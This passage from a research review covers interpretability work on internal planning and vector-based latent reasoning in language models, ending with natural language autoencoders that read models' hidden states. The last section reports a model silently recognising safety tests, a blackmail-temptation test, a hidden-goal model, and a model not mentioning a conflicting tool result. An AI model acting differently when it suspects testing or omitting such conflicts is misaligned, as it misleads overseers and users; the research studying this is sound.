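When a model writes "The capital of Texas is Austin", it may already represent Austin at the word "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". But the model would still write "is" without the representation, so only the first condition holds.

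Hanna and Ameisen's main example does require both. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", the model should continue with "an accountant". It has to write the article before the noun, and it can choose "an" over "a" only if the noun already influences that choice. Using a version of circuit tracing, they found that in Qwen3-14B, features that represent "accountant" are active at the word "is" and activate other features that promote "an".

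The researchers then changed these planning features. Setting them to zero made "an" less likely where the model had been right, and multiplying them by five made it more likely where the model had been wrong. The same changes hardly affected sentences that needed "a", the more common article and seemingly the default. Multiplying randomly chosen features did not improve accuracy. When the researchers froze all the other features, so that the planning features could affect the output only directly, the effects were much weaker. Most of the influence therefore passes through the intermediate features that promote the article.

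This ability depends on model size. The researchers tested five Qwen-3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Only the largest chose "an" reliably, in over 80% of the cases that needed it, while the two smallest always chose "a". The smaller models could often produce the right noun. In a similar test about counting animals, they gave the right number but wrote "there are 1 dog". They could compute the right word when they reached it, but did not use it to choose the token before it.

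Rhyme tests planning over a longer distance. Hanna and Ameisen recount that Lindsey and colleagues (2025) found a representation of "rabbit" in Claude 3.5 Haiku before the model wrote a line of verse ending in that word. Changing this representation altered both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. Hanna and Ameisen looked for the same kind of planning in Qwen-3. At the end of a couplet's first line, they strengthened the features for a different rhyme. The larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, a respectable rate given that they normally rhymed only about 60% of the time.

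The words before the rhyme changed too, but the changes didn't help the models reach it. The researchers removed the last word of each second line and had the models complete the line while still steering towards the new rhyme. The models produced that rhyme about equally often after the original line and after the line written under steering. This result shows forward planning without clear backward planning, over a single line of verse.

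Hanna and Ameisen also re-examined the kind of evidence that Dong and colleagues had used, by asking models to continue a story with a sentence that introduced a new animal. In Llama-3-8B, a probe at the last token of the prompt predicted the animal fairly well. The researchers then replaced the hidden states at that token, in every layer, with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. Each model they patched switched to the other animal in under 10% of cases. The patch covered only one position, so a model could still have drawn on the rest of the prompt, but the animal that a probe could read at that position clearly did not determine the model's choice.

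### When the task requires planning ahead

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) found in *Internal Planning in Language Models* that the planning horizon varies with the task. They trained small models from scratch, some to write sentences in an artificial grammar and others to find a path through a network. They compressed the hidden states before the output into one of a limited set of codes, did the same for the hidden state behind each later token, and measured the mutual information between the first code and each later one.

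This information fell to about a fifth of its initial value within ten tokens for the grammar, but stayed high for path-finding. On short paths with two intermediate points, the early hidden states contained more information about the second than about the first, as if the model were working backwards from the goal.

Each network had two correct paths, which shared no intermediate points, and a decoy that didn't solve the problem. When a model wrote one correct path, its early hidden states also carried information about the other. On short paths, models trained in the usual way carried 7.6 times as much information about the unused correct path as about the decoy. On longer paths, accuracy fell from 92% to 60% and the ratio was 1.45. These are averages of shared information, and the researchers did not intervene on the hidden states, so the results don't meet Hanna and Ameisen's conditions.

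The results for the path-finding models seem to contradict Xu and colleagues' results on Cycle, which also involves following paths. One difference is that Xu's models could explore the network in writing before they answered, whereas the path-finding models had to write the correct path immediately. Training may therefore produce internal planning mainly when a model can't work through the problem in writing first. If so, a strong length penalty could cause a model to do some of its planning in its hidden states, although none of these experiments tested that. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning may further encourage planning, because the model then has to continue from text it generated itself.

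### A written plan with no earlier plan behind it

A model that prepares only the next few tokens can write "time per type, then add" without having settled on that method beforehand. Each word of the plan depends on the question and the words already written. The completed plan is part of the input for every later token, so the model can follow it when working out the sums. In that case the model uses the plan, but the plan does not record a decision made before it was written.

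Running a model many times on the same question can sometimes establish this without a probe. The hidden states for the question are the same in every run, because the program has not yet made any random choices between tokens. Suppose that in 100 runs the model writes "time per type, then add" 50 times and "count each crossword as two sudokus" 50 times. The hidden states at the end of the question can contain both options and their probabilities, but not the choice between them, because that choice was made when the program randomly selected the plan's words. If all 100 runs produce the same plan, the experiment is inconclusive, since the model may have settled on the method in advance or may arrive at it word by word each time.

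Dou and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct became more accurate when given plans written by OpenAI's o1, whereas its own plans could make it less accurate. The o1 plans helped even though they could not have been a record of anything Qwen had computed.

*Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (2026) mixes two models within one solution. A base model, not trained to reason, writes most of the text, and a reasoning model takes over at selected tokens. Planning words make up only 1.9% of the classifiable tokens in the base model's own solutions, but 33.3% of those that the reasoning model takes over. The base model still does most of the routine calculation, but the reasoning model supplies part of the solution's structure. These percentages don't measure how much each planning word changed the result.

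### Editing the plan

In a fuller test, a researcher would edit a model's plan and read its hidden states before and after the edit. This works best on a question with two valid methods, like Carmen's. The researcher first checks whether the hidden states at the end of the question already favour one method. The model then writes its plan, say "time per type, then add", and the researcher replaces it with "count each crossword as two sudokus". If the model follows the edit, it should write 3 × 2 + 8 = 14 and then 14 × 5 = 70. Both methods give 70, so the researcher has to check the steps as well as the answer.

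After the edit, the new plan implies the number 14 but does not state it. The researcher can look for 14 in the hidden states before the model writes it.

| Do the hidden states favour a method before the plan? | Does the solution follow the edited plan? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | The written plan determined the method |
| Yes | Yes | An internal plan existed, but the text overrode it |
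| Yes | No | The internal plan guides the solution regardless of the text |
| No | No | The model finds its method as it goes, or the probe missed a plan |

A "yes" in the first column needs support from patching because of results like the one with the animals. The original plan could be a record in either "yes" row.

Wang and Zhang ran part of the text half of this test on their preplans. They replaced a model's own preplan and let it write the plan and solution freely. The table gives the percentage of MATH-500 problems for which the most common of 16 answers was correct:

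| Preplan | Qwen3-4B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 97.2 | 84.8 | 88.6 | 65.8 |
| Its own, with sentences shuffled | 96.4 | 82.6 | 87.2 | 57.8 |
| Generic, with no content | 94.2 | 80.2 | 86.4 | 59.4 |
| From a different problem | 46.8 | 27.8 | 36.4 | 37.0 |

The collapse in the last row shows that the models do not ignore the preplan. But a generic preplan lowered their scores by only 2.2 to 6.4 points, so on most problems they didn't need the information in their own. A misleading preplan can hurt performance far more than a good one helps. Wang and Zhang argue that a preplan's content matters but its sentence order doesn't. The Qwen results fit this, but Llama did slightly worse with its own preplan shuffled than with an empty one.

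They also attribute the models' reliance on the preplan to the reward for agreement. Testing this would require the same swap in models trained without the reward, and they report it only for the fully trained ones. Accuracy also doesn't show whether a model given the wrong preplan followed that preplan's method or was just confused. Mouseli and Moayedi's swaps are more specific, because the file the agent moved showed whether it had acted on the inserted reasoning.

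Models do not always follow a plan closely. *Enhancing Language Model Reasoning with Structured Multi-Level Modeling* (2026) trained one set of add-on weights to write plans and another to carry them out, and reported that the second sometimes departed from the plan. *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) inserted altered steps into models' reasoning. The models sometimes ignored a step that read like an ordinary continuation and continued with their earlier reasoning, but they usually followed the step more often when it was worded as a correction of what came before. A researcher who replaces Carmen's plan without comment might therefore conclude that the model ignores its plans, even though the same edit would have changed the solution if it had been introduced with "Wait, there is a better way".

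## Models that reason in vectors instead of words

A model that reasons with latent tokens writes nothing between the question and the answer, so researchers have no written plan to edit or trace to compress. If the model solves Carmen's problem in steps, those steps exist only as vectors. A researcher who finds a 40 in one of these vectors knows the model did not copy it from its own writing. But the researcher still has to describe the steps in words, and some of that description may come from the method used to read the vectors instead of the vectors themselves.

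### How training turns steps into vectors

Most of this research uses two designs, Coconut, which Hao and colleagues introduced in 2024, and CODI, which Zhenyi Shen and colleagues introduced in 2025. In both, a special marker tells the model to start reasoning. The model then produces a fixed number of latent tokens, often six, each of which carries a result from the top layer back to the bottom, and a second marker tells it to write its answer. (CODI also passes each vector through a small trained network before feeding it back in.)

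Coconut starts as a model that writes its steps. Training then replaces the steps with vectors, beginning with the first. With two vectors per step, Carmen's problem goes through these stages:

| Stage | Between the question and the answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40, 30 + 40 = 70 |
| 1 | two vectors, 5 × 8 = 40, 30 + 40 = 70 |
| 2 | four vectors, 30 + 40 = 70 |
| 3 | six vectors |

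Like implicit chain of thought, the schedule deletes written steps, but it replaces them with vectors. The training loss covers only the remaining text and doesn't specify what the vectors should contain. At stage 1, the model has to write "30 + 40" without first writing 30, so a vector that encodes 30 makes the remaining text easier to predict.

CODI has a single training stage, in which the same model plays two roles. As the teacher, it learns to write the full trace and the answer. As the student, it produces the vectors and then the answer. Training also pulls the student's hidden states towards the teacher's at one token just before the answer, such as the colon in "The answer is:". Kuzina, Whatmough and colleagues (2025), in *KAVA*, write this part of the loss as

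$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CODI}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\left|\text{sg}[h^{\ell}_{\text{teacher}}] - h^{\ell}_{\text{student}}\right|,$$

where $L$ is the number of layers and "sg" means that this term leaves the teacher unchanged. By the time it reaches the colon, the teacher has read its own working, and the student has to arrive at a similar state without it. The training traces leave out the last step, because otherwise the teacher could copy the answer from the line above and its hidden state at the colon would be less informative. When Kuzina and colleagues kept the last step in, the accuracy of a model trained with this loss fell from 53.4% to 47.2%.

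Both designs start from human-readable traces because nobody knows what a correct vector looks like. The written steps give training a target besides the final answer. They may also be why people can read the resulting vectors. Dilgren and Wiegreffe make this point about their own results, and warn that models that learn to reason in vectors during pretraining could be much harder to read.

### Logic puzzles that need no vectors

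Dilgren and Wiegreffe first tested whether the models needed their vectors, since a vector that doesn't affect the answer does little to explain it. They trained GPT-2 Small and Llama-3.2-1B with both designs on the arithmetic problems of GSM8k-Aug and on two sets of logic puzzles, PrOntoQA and ProsQA. The puzzles give rules such as "every bompus is a wumpus" and ask which category an invented creature belongs to. GPT-2 trained with Coconut solved 98.0% of the ProsQA puzzles, compared with 76.0% for a model trained to answer immediately and 74.2% for one trained to write its steps.

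The researchers then inserted the end marker early, after zero to five vectors. On both sets of puzzles, the Coconut models almost always gave the same answer with no vectors as with six. The CODI models needed on average at most 4% of their vectors before their answers stopped changing, while the models that wrote their steps needed 47% to 98% of those steps. In another test, the researchers replaced each vector with the average vector at that position across many problems, and accuracy on the puzzles changed by at most 0.2 percentage points.

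Coconut's advantage must have come from something else. One difference was that the latent models, unlike those that answered immediately, had trained on written reasoning. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore trained models that could answer in all three ways, so that each way had the same training data. The GPT-2 version of Coconut now solved 94.2% of ProsQA with or without its vectors. CODI's two scores differed by at most 0.4 points on both sets of puzzles. Learning from written traces had apparently made the models better at answering immediately.

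They also noticed that every PrOntoQA puzzle has a shortcut. At each branch, the correct category is the one that leads to the most further categories, and it is also the one the question mentions most often. A model could therefore solve the puzzles by counting how often each category is mentioned. If it did, a researcher who assumed it was applying the rules one by one would be looking for steps that never happened.

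These results also weaken the popular claim that a single latent vector can follow several lines of reasoning at once, an ability usually called *superposition*. Hao and colleagues had found that Coconut's first vector on ProsQA gave some probability to several categories, and they suggested that the model was searching several branches in parallel. Dilgren and Wiegreffe report that the most probable category was already the model's final answer, so the pattern looks more like an early decision than a search.

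Zhu and colleagues did find signs of parallel search, but in a two-layer model that they trained from scratch. Dilgren and Wiegreffe describe a later study by Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach, *The Illusion of Superposition?* (2026), that reconciles the two findings. Models trained from scratch to reason in vectors searched in parallel on ProsQA, while models that started from ordinary language models did not. It is unclear whether models trained from scratch with more than two layers would also search in parallel. Starting from an ordinary language model is closer to how developers build most latent reasoning models today.

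### Finding a valid trace in the vectors

On arithmetic, by contrast, replacing the vectors with averages lowered accuracy on GSM8k-Aug by 5.8 to 31.5 points, so those models did depend on what their vectors contained. But in the models trained to answer immediately, with vectors, or with written steps, using vectors instead of answering immediately changed accuracy by between −2.4 and +5.9 points, while written steps beat vectors by 3.5 to 29.3 points. A model that has only learned to reason in vectors may therefore rely on them for problems that a differently trained model of the same size can solve without them.

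The readings for Carmen's problem mentioned earlier came from the Coconut version of GPT-2. In more detail, they were:

| Vector | Ranked first | Also in the top three |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | answer marker | 3, 10 |
| 2 | 30 | 20 |
| 3 | end-of-text marker | "whereas" |
| 4 | answer marker | 5, 8 |
| 5 | 40 | 44 |
| 6 | answer marker | 30 |
| Output after the sixth | 70 | 74 |

The 30 reappears in second place just before the model adds it to the 40. Few readings are this clear, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe wrote a program to search the whole test set for traces. It starts from the answer, looks for the numbers that produce it among the top ten tokens at earlier positions, and continues backwards until it has found every step or run out of vectors.

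When the Coconut version of GPT-2 answered correctly, the search found the dataset's own trace in 54% of cases. The rate rose to 65% when any of several valid traces counted, and to the 93% given earlier when the program could take starting numbers such as 10 and 3 from the question. The other three models reached 65% to 71% with numbers from the question and only 8% to 17% without them. They mostly store results such as 30 and 40 and leave the starting numbers in the question, where attention can still reach them.

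The search found traces borrowed from other problems at most 8% of the time, but this is a fairly easy test because those traces have different numbers and usually a different answer. A harder test would use traces that combine the question's own numbers wrongly, for example by multiplying Carmen's 10 minutes by her 8 sudokus. If the search often found these traces, the vectors might hold many possible calculations instead of the steps of one solution.

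The search found readable traces less often on longer problems. In the Coconut version of GPT-2, it succeeded on 99% of correctly answered two-step problems but only 38% of those with five steps. For CODI with GPT-2, the figures were 85% and 20%. Some of these failures come from the search method. In one problem, the Coconut version of GPT-2 seems to have stored 30% as 30, while the trace used in the search divided 30 by 100. In another, it added three numbers at once, while all the listed traces took two additions. The true share of problems with a readable trace is therefore probably higher, but these examples aren't enough to estimate how much higher.

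The search also found a valid trace behind 24% to 36% of wrong answers. In one problem, Bailey saves $5 a week for 8 weeks and ends up with $100, and the model must find how much she started with. The vectors contained 40, and the correct answer, 60, was among the top tokens near the end, but 140 (100 + 40) ranked higher, and the model gave that as its answer. Someone who read only the recovered trace, 5 × 8 = 40 and 100 − 40 = 60, would see a valid solution that the model did not follow.

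### Changing the question to check a step

The first search needs a list of valid traces, so it doesn't help when a model makes a mistake nobody anticipated. Dilgren and Wiegreffe's second method builds a trace from the vectors. It assumes that the top-ranked number in each vector is the result of a step and lists the sums that could have produced it. It then changes a number in the question and checks whether the vector changes as the proposed step predicts.

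In their example, Ali has 22 medals, Izzy has 5 fewer than Ali, and the total number awarded is 10 times what the two of them have. The third vector of the CODI version of Llama gives 17. This could be Izzy's medals, 22 − 5, but 5 + 22 − 10 is also 17. Changing the question separates the two:

| Change to the question | 22 − 5 predicts | 5 + 22 − 10 predicts | Number in the third vector |
|---|---|---|---|
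| 22 becomes 23 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| 5 becomes 6 | 16 | 18 | 16 |
| 10 becomes 20 | 17 | 7 | 17 |

The researchers ran this test on 460 problems whose numbers were all different and one token long. They tested each proposed step with three changes to its operands. In the Coconut version of GPT-2, the method found a complete trace for 93% of correct answers if every step had to pass at least one test, 84% if it had to pass two, and 67% if it had to pass all three. The wrong explanation of Ali's 17 passes one test, so the 93% figure probably includes some wrong steps. Requiring all three passes, however, rejects a true step whenever the model miscalculates one of the changed problems.

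With Coconut, the larger Llama model was harder to read than GPT-2, with a success rate up to 49 percentage points lower. Wrong answers were also much less likely than correct ones to have a complete trace, by up to 62 points in the GPT-2 version. A missing trace is a useful warning that an answer may be wrong, but the method works least well on wrong answers, which most need explaining.

The medals problem also raises doubt about the order of the steps. The second vector's top number was 39, the two friends' combined total, and it appeared before Izzy's 17. The program found no sum that could have produced 39 from the numbers available at that point, so it left this reading out and placed 22 + 17 = 39 at the fifth vector, where 39 appeared again. The early total was not a coincidence, because when Ali had 23 medals, the second vector gave the correct new total, 41, again before Izzy's 18.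 The model might have doubled Ali's medals and subtracted 5. When Izzy had 6 fewer medals than Ali instead of 5, the second vector gave 40 rather than 38, and the model answered 400, ten times the mistaken total. This is only one problem, and the model could have computed Izzy's medals earlier in a form that vocabulary projection missed. Still, every step in a recovered trace can pass its tests even if the model did not compute the steps in that order.

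Dilgren and Wiegreffe do not claim that the model uses either kind of trace to reach its answer. Changing the question shows that the number in a vector depends on the question in the right way. To find out whether the answer depends on that number, a researcher has to change the vector and keep the question the same.

### Which vectors the answer depends on

Cywiński and colleagues did this for CODI in a post on the forum LessWrong in December 2025. As Dilgren and Wiegreffe summarise it, the third and fifth of CODI's six vectors held the first two intermediate results of three-step problems, and activation patching confirmed that the model's answers depended on those results. Cywiński and colleagues also measured how much the vectors helped compared with having the same model answer immediately. They found a gain of 4.9 percentage points, whereas Dilgren and Wiegreffe found a loss of 2.4.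 Both figures are far below the 24.7-point gain in the original CODI paper, which compared separately trained models.

Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, give the most detailed account of where each number goes. They trained a small three-layer CODI model on chains of multiplication. The model receives several numbers $x_1, x_2, \dots$ and has to update a running result $s$:

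$$s_1 = x_1, \qquad s_t = s_{t-1}\,x_t + 1 \pmod{50}$$

For the numbers 4, 9 and 6, the first step gives 4 × 9 + 1 = 37. The second gives 37 × 6 + 1 = 223, and the remainder after dividing by 50 is 23. The model has to produce 23 without writing 37.

On two-step problems like this one, the intermediate result was readable in all six vectors, with an average probability between 0.36 and 0.71, but the last number in the question was not. That number went directly to the answer position, where the model combined it with the intermediate result. The model therefore did the final step after the latent reasoning had ended, and a trace decoded from the vectors alone would omit it.

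Patching supports this account. When the researchers changed the last number in the question, restoring the original hidden states at the vectors never brought back the original answer, but restoring the hidden state at the answer position after the second layer always did. When they changed the second number, restoring the first vector brought back the answer about 80% of the time. Restoring one of the later vectors had no effect, even though the intermediate result was readable there too. Some of those later vectors may hold spare copies of the result, which would explain the lack of effect because restoring one copy leaves the others unchanged. Either way, being able to read a number from a vector was a poor guide to how much that vector affected the answer.

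On three-step problems, the model formed both intermediate results. With four or more steps, usually only the last one or two were readable. The model may not have needed the others. Multiplying by 10 in this system gives the same remainder whether the running result was 3, 8 or 13, so most of the earlier history stops affecting the answer. When the modulus is prime, multiplying different running results by the same nonzero number gives different remainders, so the whole history still affects the answer. On problems with a prime modulus, the model's accuracy fell and the readable intermediate results faded or disappeared.

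The number of readable steps therefore depends on the task as well as the model. Patching also showed that the vectors carried some information about earlier numbers even in long problems where no early result was readable. If a decoded trace begins halfway through a calculation, the model may have skipped the first half or stored its results in a form the standard tools can't read.

### How faithful are "faithful" encodings?

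Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) draw a stronger conclusion in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*. They trained Coconut and CODI versions of models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, far larger than GPT-2, and describe the latent vectors as "faithful, compressed encodings of the reasoning process". They base this partly on a comparison with written reasoning, in which they trained a linear map to predict the model's hidden state at the end of each written step from the corresponding latent vectors. The predictions were much closer to those hidden states than the unmapped vectors were, with cosine similarity (where 1 means the same direction) higher by 0.61. In a separate test, projecting the vectors directly onto the vocabulary gave the right token 38% of the time.

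These results suggest that the vectors encode something related to the written steps. But a vector and a written step will have much in common just because they concern the same question. The mapped vectors matched the written steps better than the unmapped vectors did, which shows that the map learned something, but this could be the topic of the problem or the usual style of a second step. Pairing each vector with a step from a different problem, as Dilgren and Wiegreffe did with their traces, would show how much of the match is specific to the reasoning.

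Chang and colleagues also changed the vectors and recorded how often the answer changed:

| Change | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| Remove all the vectors | 10.7% |
| Keep only the first vector | 8.7% |
| Turn an early vector towards one linked to an answer | 21.5% |
| Adjust an early vector to make the correct answer likelier | 24.1% |
| Insert the vectors from another problem | 2.5% |
| Insert the written trace from another problem | 95.0% |

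They take the first two rows as evidence that the early vectors matter most. But removing all of them left almost nine in ten answers unchanged, and keeping the first one raised that share by only 2 percentage points. So even if the vectors encoded every step perfectly, they wouldn't explain the answers to most of these problems. The deliberate adjustments had larger effects, which shows that these vectors can influence an answer, but not that their usual content does.

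The most informative rows are the last two, where a written trace from another problem nearly always changed the answer and another problem's vectors almost never did. Chang and colleagues interpret the transplant more favourably, because the result moved in the other problem's direction 48.3% of the time with vectors, compared with 30.0% with text. But if a small shift is about equally likely to go either way by chance, vectors that transfer nothing would also produce a figure close to 48.3%.

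In this report's terms, the study offers moderate evidence that the vectors encode reasoning steps and weak evidence that the models use them. It did not test whether the models carried out those steps in order. Chang and colleagues also used their findings to adjust the vectors while the models were answering, and accuracy rose by 0.4 to 1.8 points. That gain is useful in practice, but an adjustment can improve answers even if the vectors don't faithfully represent the models' reasoning.

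### Equally accurate models, one readable and one not

If vectors are readable because the training text was readable, then changing the style of that text should change how readable the vectors are. Kuzina and colleagues' method, KaVa, provides a test. Like CODI, it trains a student that reasons in vectors alongside a teacher that writes its steps. It adds a second training signal from the teacher's *key-value cache*, the stored vectors that attention uses to look up information about earlier tokens. KaVa shrinks this cache to the number of latent tokens, keeping entries that the answer attends to and that do not repeat each other, and trains the student to match the remaining entries.

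Kuzina and colleagues trained one version on traces that contained only equations and another on traces written in full sentences. They applied vocabulary projection to both on the same problem, which asks for the total price of two $650 televisions after a 25% discount. The top tokens in the first version's vectors began 650, ×, 2, =, 130, 0, which spells out the first step of the teacher's solution, 650 × 2 = 1300. The second-ranked tokens included parts of the same step in reverse, 2 × 650, possibly because the order of the two numbers was not yet fixed. The other version's vectors projected to words such as "total" and "of", followed by a long run of dollar signs. Both versions correctly answered 975.

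The two versions were also about equally accurate. With Llama-3.2-1B, the one trained on equations solved 56.5% of the GSM8K test and the one trained on sentences solved 55.7%. So a model can reason in vectors about as well even when the usual method cannot read them. Kuzina and colleagues suggest that shrinking a long cache mixes entries from different words, so a vector no longer corresponds to any one token. If they are right, the unreadable version may well compute the same 1300 and store it differently.

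This limits what we can conclude from the high success rates on GSM8k-Aug. Dilgren and Wiegreffe's models also learned from traces of bare equations, with numbers that mostly fit in one token. Those conditions are close to ideal for vocabulary projection, and most of the reasoning people want to monitor is very different from these traces.

### Training a model to explain its own vectors

Another option is to make readability part of the training. Zhao, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Think in Latent, Explain in Language*, train a single model to reason in vectors and also to translate those vectors into words. If $Q$ is the question, $Z$ the vectors, $A$ the answer and $C$ the written steps, the main version of the loss is

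$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{|A|}\log p(A \mid Q, Z)\; -\; \frac{1}{|C|}\log p(C \mid Z).$$

The first term rewards a correct answer, and the second rewards a correct explanation, which the model must write from the vectors without seeing the question. For arithmetic, training begins with one vector per written step and a loss that covers one step at a time. Later training uses six vectors and the full explanation.

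Hiding the question is sensible, because a model that could see it could solve the problem again and ignore the vectors, much as Llama did when it restored algebra to a pruned trace. But with the question hidden, the model must store the 10 and the 3 in the vectors to write "10 × 3 = 30" from them. It does not need to store them to answer, because it can then look them up in the question, and three of Dilgren and Wiegreffe's four models mostly left such numbers out. The explanation loss therefore adds information to the vectors that the model may never use to answer.

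Adding the explanation loss changes the model's accuracy, which a tool that only read the vectors would not do. With Llama-3.2-1B, the simplest version of the method solved 34.0% of GSM8K without the loss and 35.0% with it. In the two-stage version, adding the loss to the first stage raised accuracy from 38.0% to 42.5%, but lowered it from 52.7% to 49.7% on SVAMP, another set of word problems. Zhao and colleagues present the loss's effect on the model as an advantage, since they want it to produce better-organised vectors, and it often does improve accuracy. But because the loss changes the model, the explanations cannot be evidence about how the model would have reasoned without the extra training.

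Even about the model that the training produced, the explanations can be inaccurate, as an example from Zhao and colleagues shows. Tom sails at 10 miles per hour from 1 to 4 PM and returns at 6 miles per hour, and the model must work out how long the return takes. Its explanation was correct (4 − 1 = 3, 3 × 10 = 30 and 30 / 6 = 5), but its answer was 2. Zhao and colleagues conclude that "self-explainable" should mean only that the model can decode its vectors, with no guarantee that the decoded text is the reasoning behind the answer.

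Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o score how well the explanation matched the answer, from 0 to 1, on a set of questions about images. In the version with the best overall score, the average was 0.53 when the model answered correctly and 0.24 when it did not. They see this gap as a sign that the explanations reflect real reasoning. A simpler reason for the gap is that training pushes the answer and the explanation towards the same correct solution, so they tend to agree whenever both succeed, even if the model produces them separately. The low score on wrong answers is more worrying, because it means that the explanation often fails to account for the mistake, just as the explanation of Tom's voyage gave no hint that the model would answer 2.

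Training a separate decoder on a finished model would avoid reshaping the vectors, since the model's weights would stay fixed. Heima, an earlier system, uses separate decoders. Zhao and colleagues' explanations matched the reference text more closely than Heima's on most of their measures, but the explanation loss trains for that match, and the reference text describes how a person or another model would solve the problem.

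A better test would change the vectors and check the effect on both the explanation and the answer. Suppose a model of this kind explains Carmen's problem as 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70. A researcher could look for the smallest change to the vectors that turns the 40 in the explanation into 45, then run the model on the original question with the changed vectors. If the answer changes to 75, the explanation and the answer draw on the same stored number. If the answer stays at 70, the training has probably added a readable copy of the solution that the model doesn't use to answer.

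## Text generated from hidden states

Models that write ordinary traces also hold results in their hidden states. An *activation verbalizer* is a model trained to describe a hidden state in a short passage. It takes the hidden state as input, either alongside the original text or in place of it. Its output is a third kind of short text about reasoning, besides the traces that models write themselves and the ones that compressors produce. Unlike a compressor that works only from the trace, a verbalizer can draw on the hidden state, so it might recover something the trace left out.

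A verbalizer is also a language model, so its descriptions can draw on its own training. If its description of a hidden state from Carmen's problem mentions 14 × 5, the model being studied may have used that shortcut, or the verbalizer may have identified the puzzle and generated the shortcut itself.

### Describing a hidden state and rebuilding it

Nobody knows the correct description of a hidden state, so there are no right answers to train a verbalizer on. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, instead reward a description if a second model can use it to rebuild the original hidden state. Their *natural language autoencoder*, or NLA, consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The verbalizer (AV) receives a hidden state $h$ in place of one word in a fixed prompt and writes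 a description $z$ of a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor (AR), a copy without the upper layers, reads only $z$ and produces a vector. Training reduces the average squared distance between this vector and the original:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim \text{AV}(h)}\left[\|h - \text{AR}(z)\|^2\right]$$

The reconstructor learns directly from the reconstruction error, while the verbalizer learns by reinforcement, with higher rewards for descriptions that lead to better reconstructions. The usual score is the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructions are no better than always guessing the average hidden state and 1 if they are perfect. If guessing the average gives an error of 1 and the reconstructions give an error of 0.3, the score is 0.7.

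This objective doesn't require the verbalizer to write readable English, and it wrote nonsense when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started from plain copies of the model. They therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and describe what a language model would need to consider to predict the next words, then fine-tuned both copies on these descriptions. The score was 0.3 to 0.4 after this *warm start* and 0.6 to 0.8 after joint training. A penalty kept the verbalizer's writing close to the style of the warm start. So the verbalizer learned to write from another model's guesses about text before it was rewarded for describing hidden states well.

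### What the descriptions revealed about Claude

One case shows how a verbalizer could supply information missing from a model's written output. A user gave Claude Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer is 491 and asked it to use a code tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model answered 491 and did not mention the conflict. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool and then relied on its own result. Circuit tracing supported this account. Features for a number ending in 91 were active while the model read the question, and they outweighed the features from the tool's output.

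Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also returned to the couplet in which Claude plans to rhyme with "rabbit". The descriptions of Opus 4.6's hidden states at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", rebuilt a hidden state from each version of the description, and added the difference to the model's real hidden state. When the added difference was large enough, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, though the method worked only about half the time. Replacing the hidden state with the one rebuilt from the edited description had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked on Claude 3.5 Haiku with an NLA trained at the layer where earlier researchers had located the planning.

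The most publicised results concern whether Claude represents a safety test as a test without writing that it is one. The researchers generated descriptions from 50 random tokens in each response and counted the response if any description referred to an evaluation. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that this happened in 16% of tests for destructive actions while coding, although the model never wrote that it suspected a test. The rate was 26% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and below 1% in ordinary use. The rate also fell or stayed level when the researchers made the prompts more realistic.

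On a test that tempts the model to commit blackmail, however, suspicions of being tested appeared less often in the NLA's descriptions than in the written reasoning. They were missing even from the descriptions at tokens next to a sentence about being tested. The descriptions can therefore omit an influence that the model has written down.

In another test, AI agents investigated a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that researchers had trained to have a hidden goal. Without access to the training data, agents with an NLA found the goal in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% for agents without one.

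The method also takes a lot of compute. The verbalizer generates about 500 tokens for every hidden state, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. They cannot trace parts of a description to parts of the hidden state, and they warn that its descriptions could contain inferences that the hidden state does not encode.

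### Does good reconstruction make a description true?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the descriptions' claims about the text the model had read. For Opus 4.6, about 64% of claims about the text's theme were correct, compared with 28% of claims about named people, places or things and 24% of claims about details. Deleting a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to be used to verify single claims. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat as training improved the reconstructions.

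An informal experiment with the small model Qwen2.5-7B shows how far the quality of an NLA's reconstruction can diverge from the truth of its text. The experimenters trained two NLAs that differed only in the warm start. Claude described each text as well as it could for one NLA, but was told to make false statements for the other, such as the claim that a Latin American textile craft began in Portuguese fishing villages. A judge model later checked the NLAs' claims against new texts and counted a claim as plausible if it was true of the text.

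| | Ordinary warm start | False warm start |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction score after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Reconstruction score after joint training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after joint training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The NLA with the false start reconstructed hidden states almost as well as the ordinary NLA, although 99.3% of its claims were still implausible. The ordinary NLA's text became less accurate as its reconstructions improved. One reason may be that Claude usually quoted the last word of the text correctly even when it made up the rest, and the last word is very useful for rebuilding the hidden state at that position. An NLA whose warm start covered only the end of the text scored 0.67.

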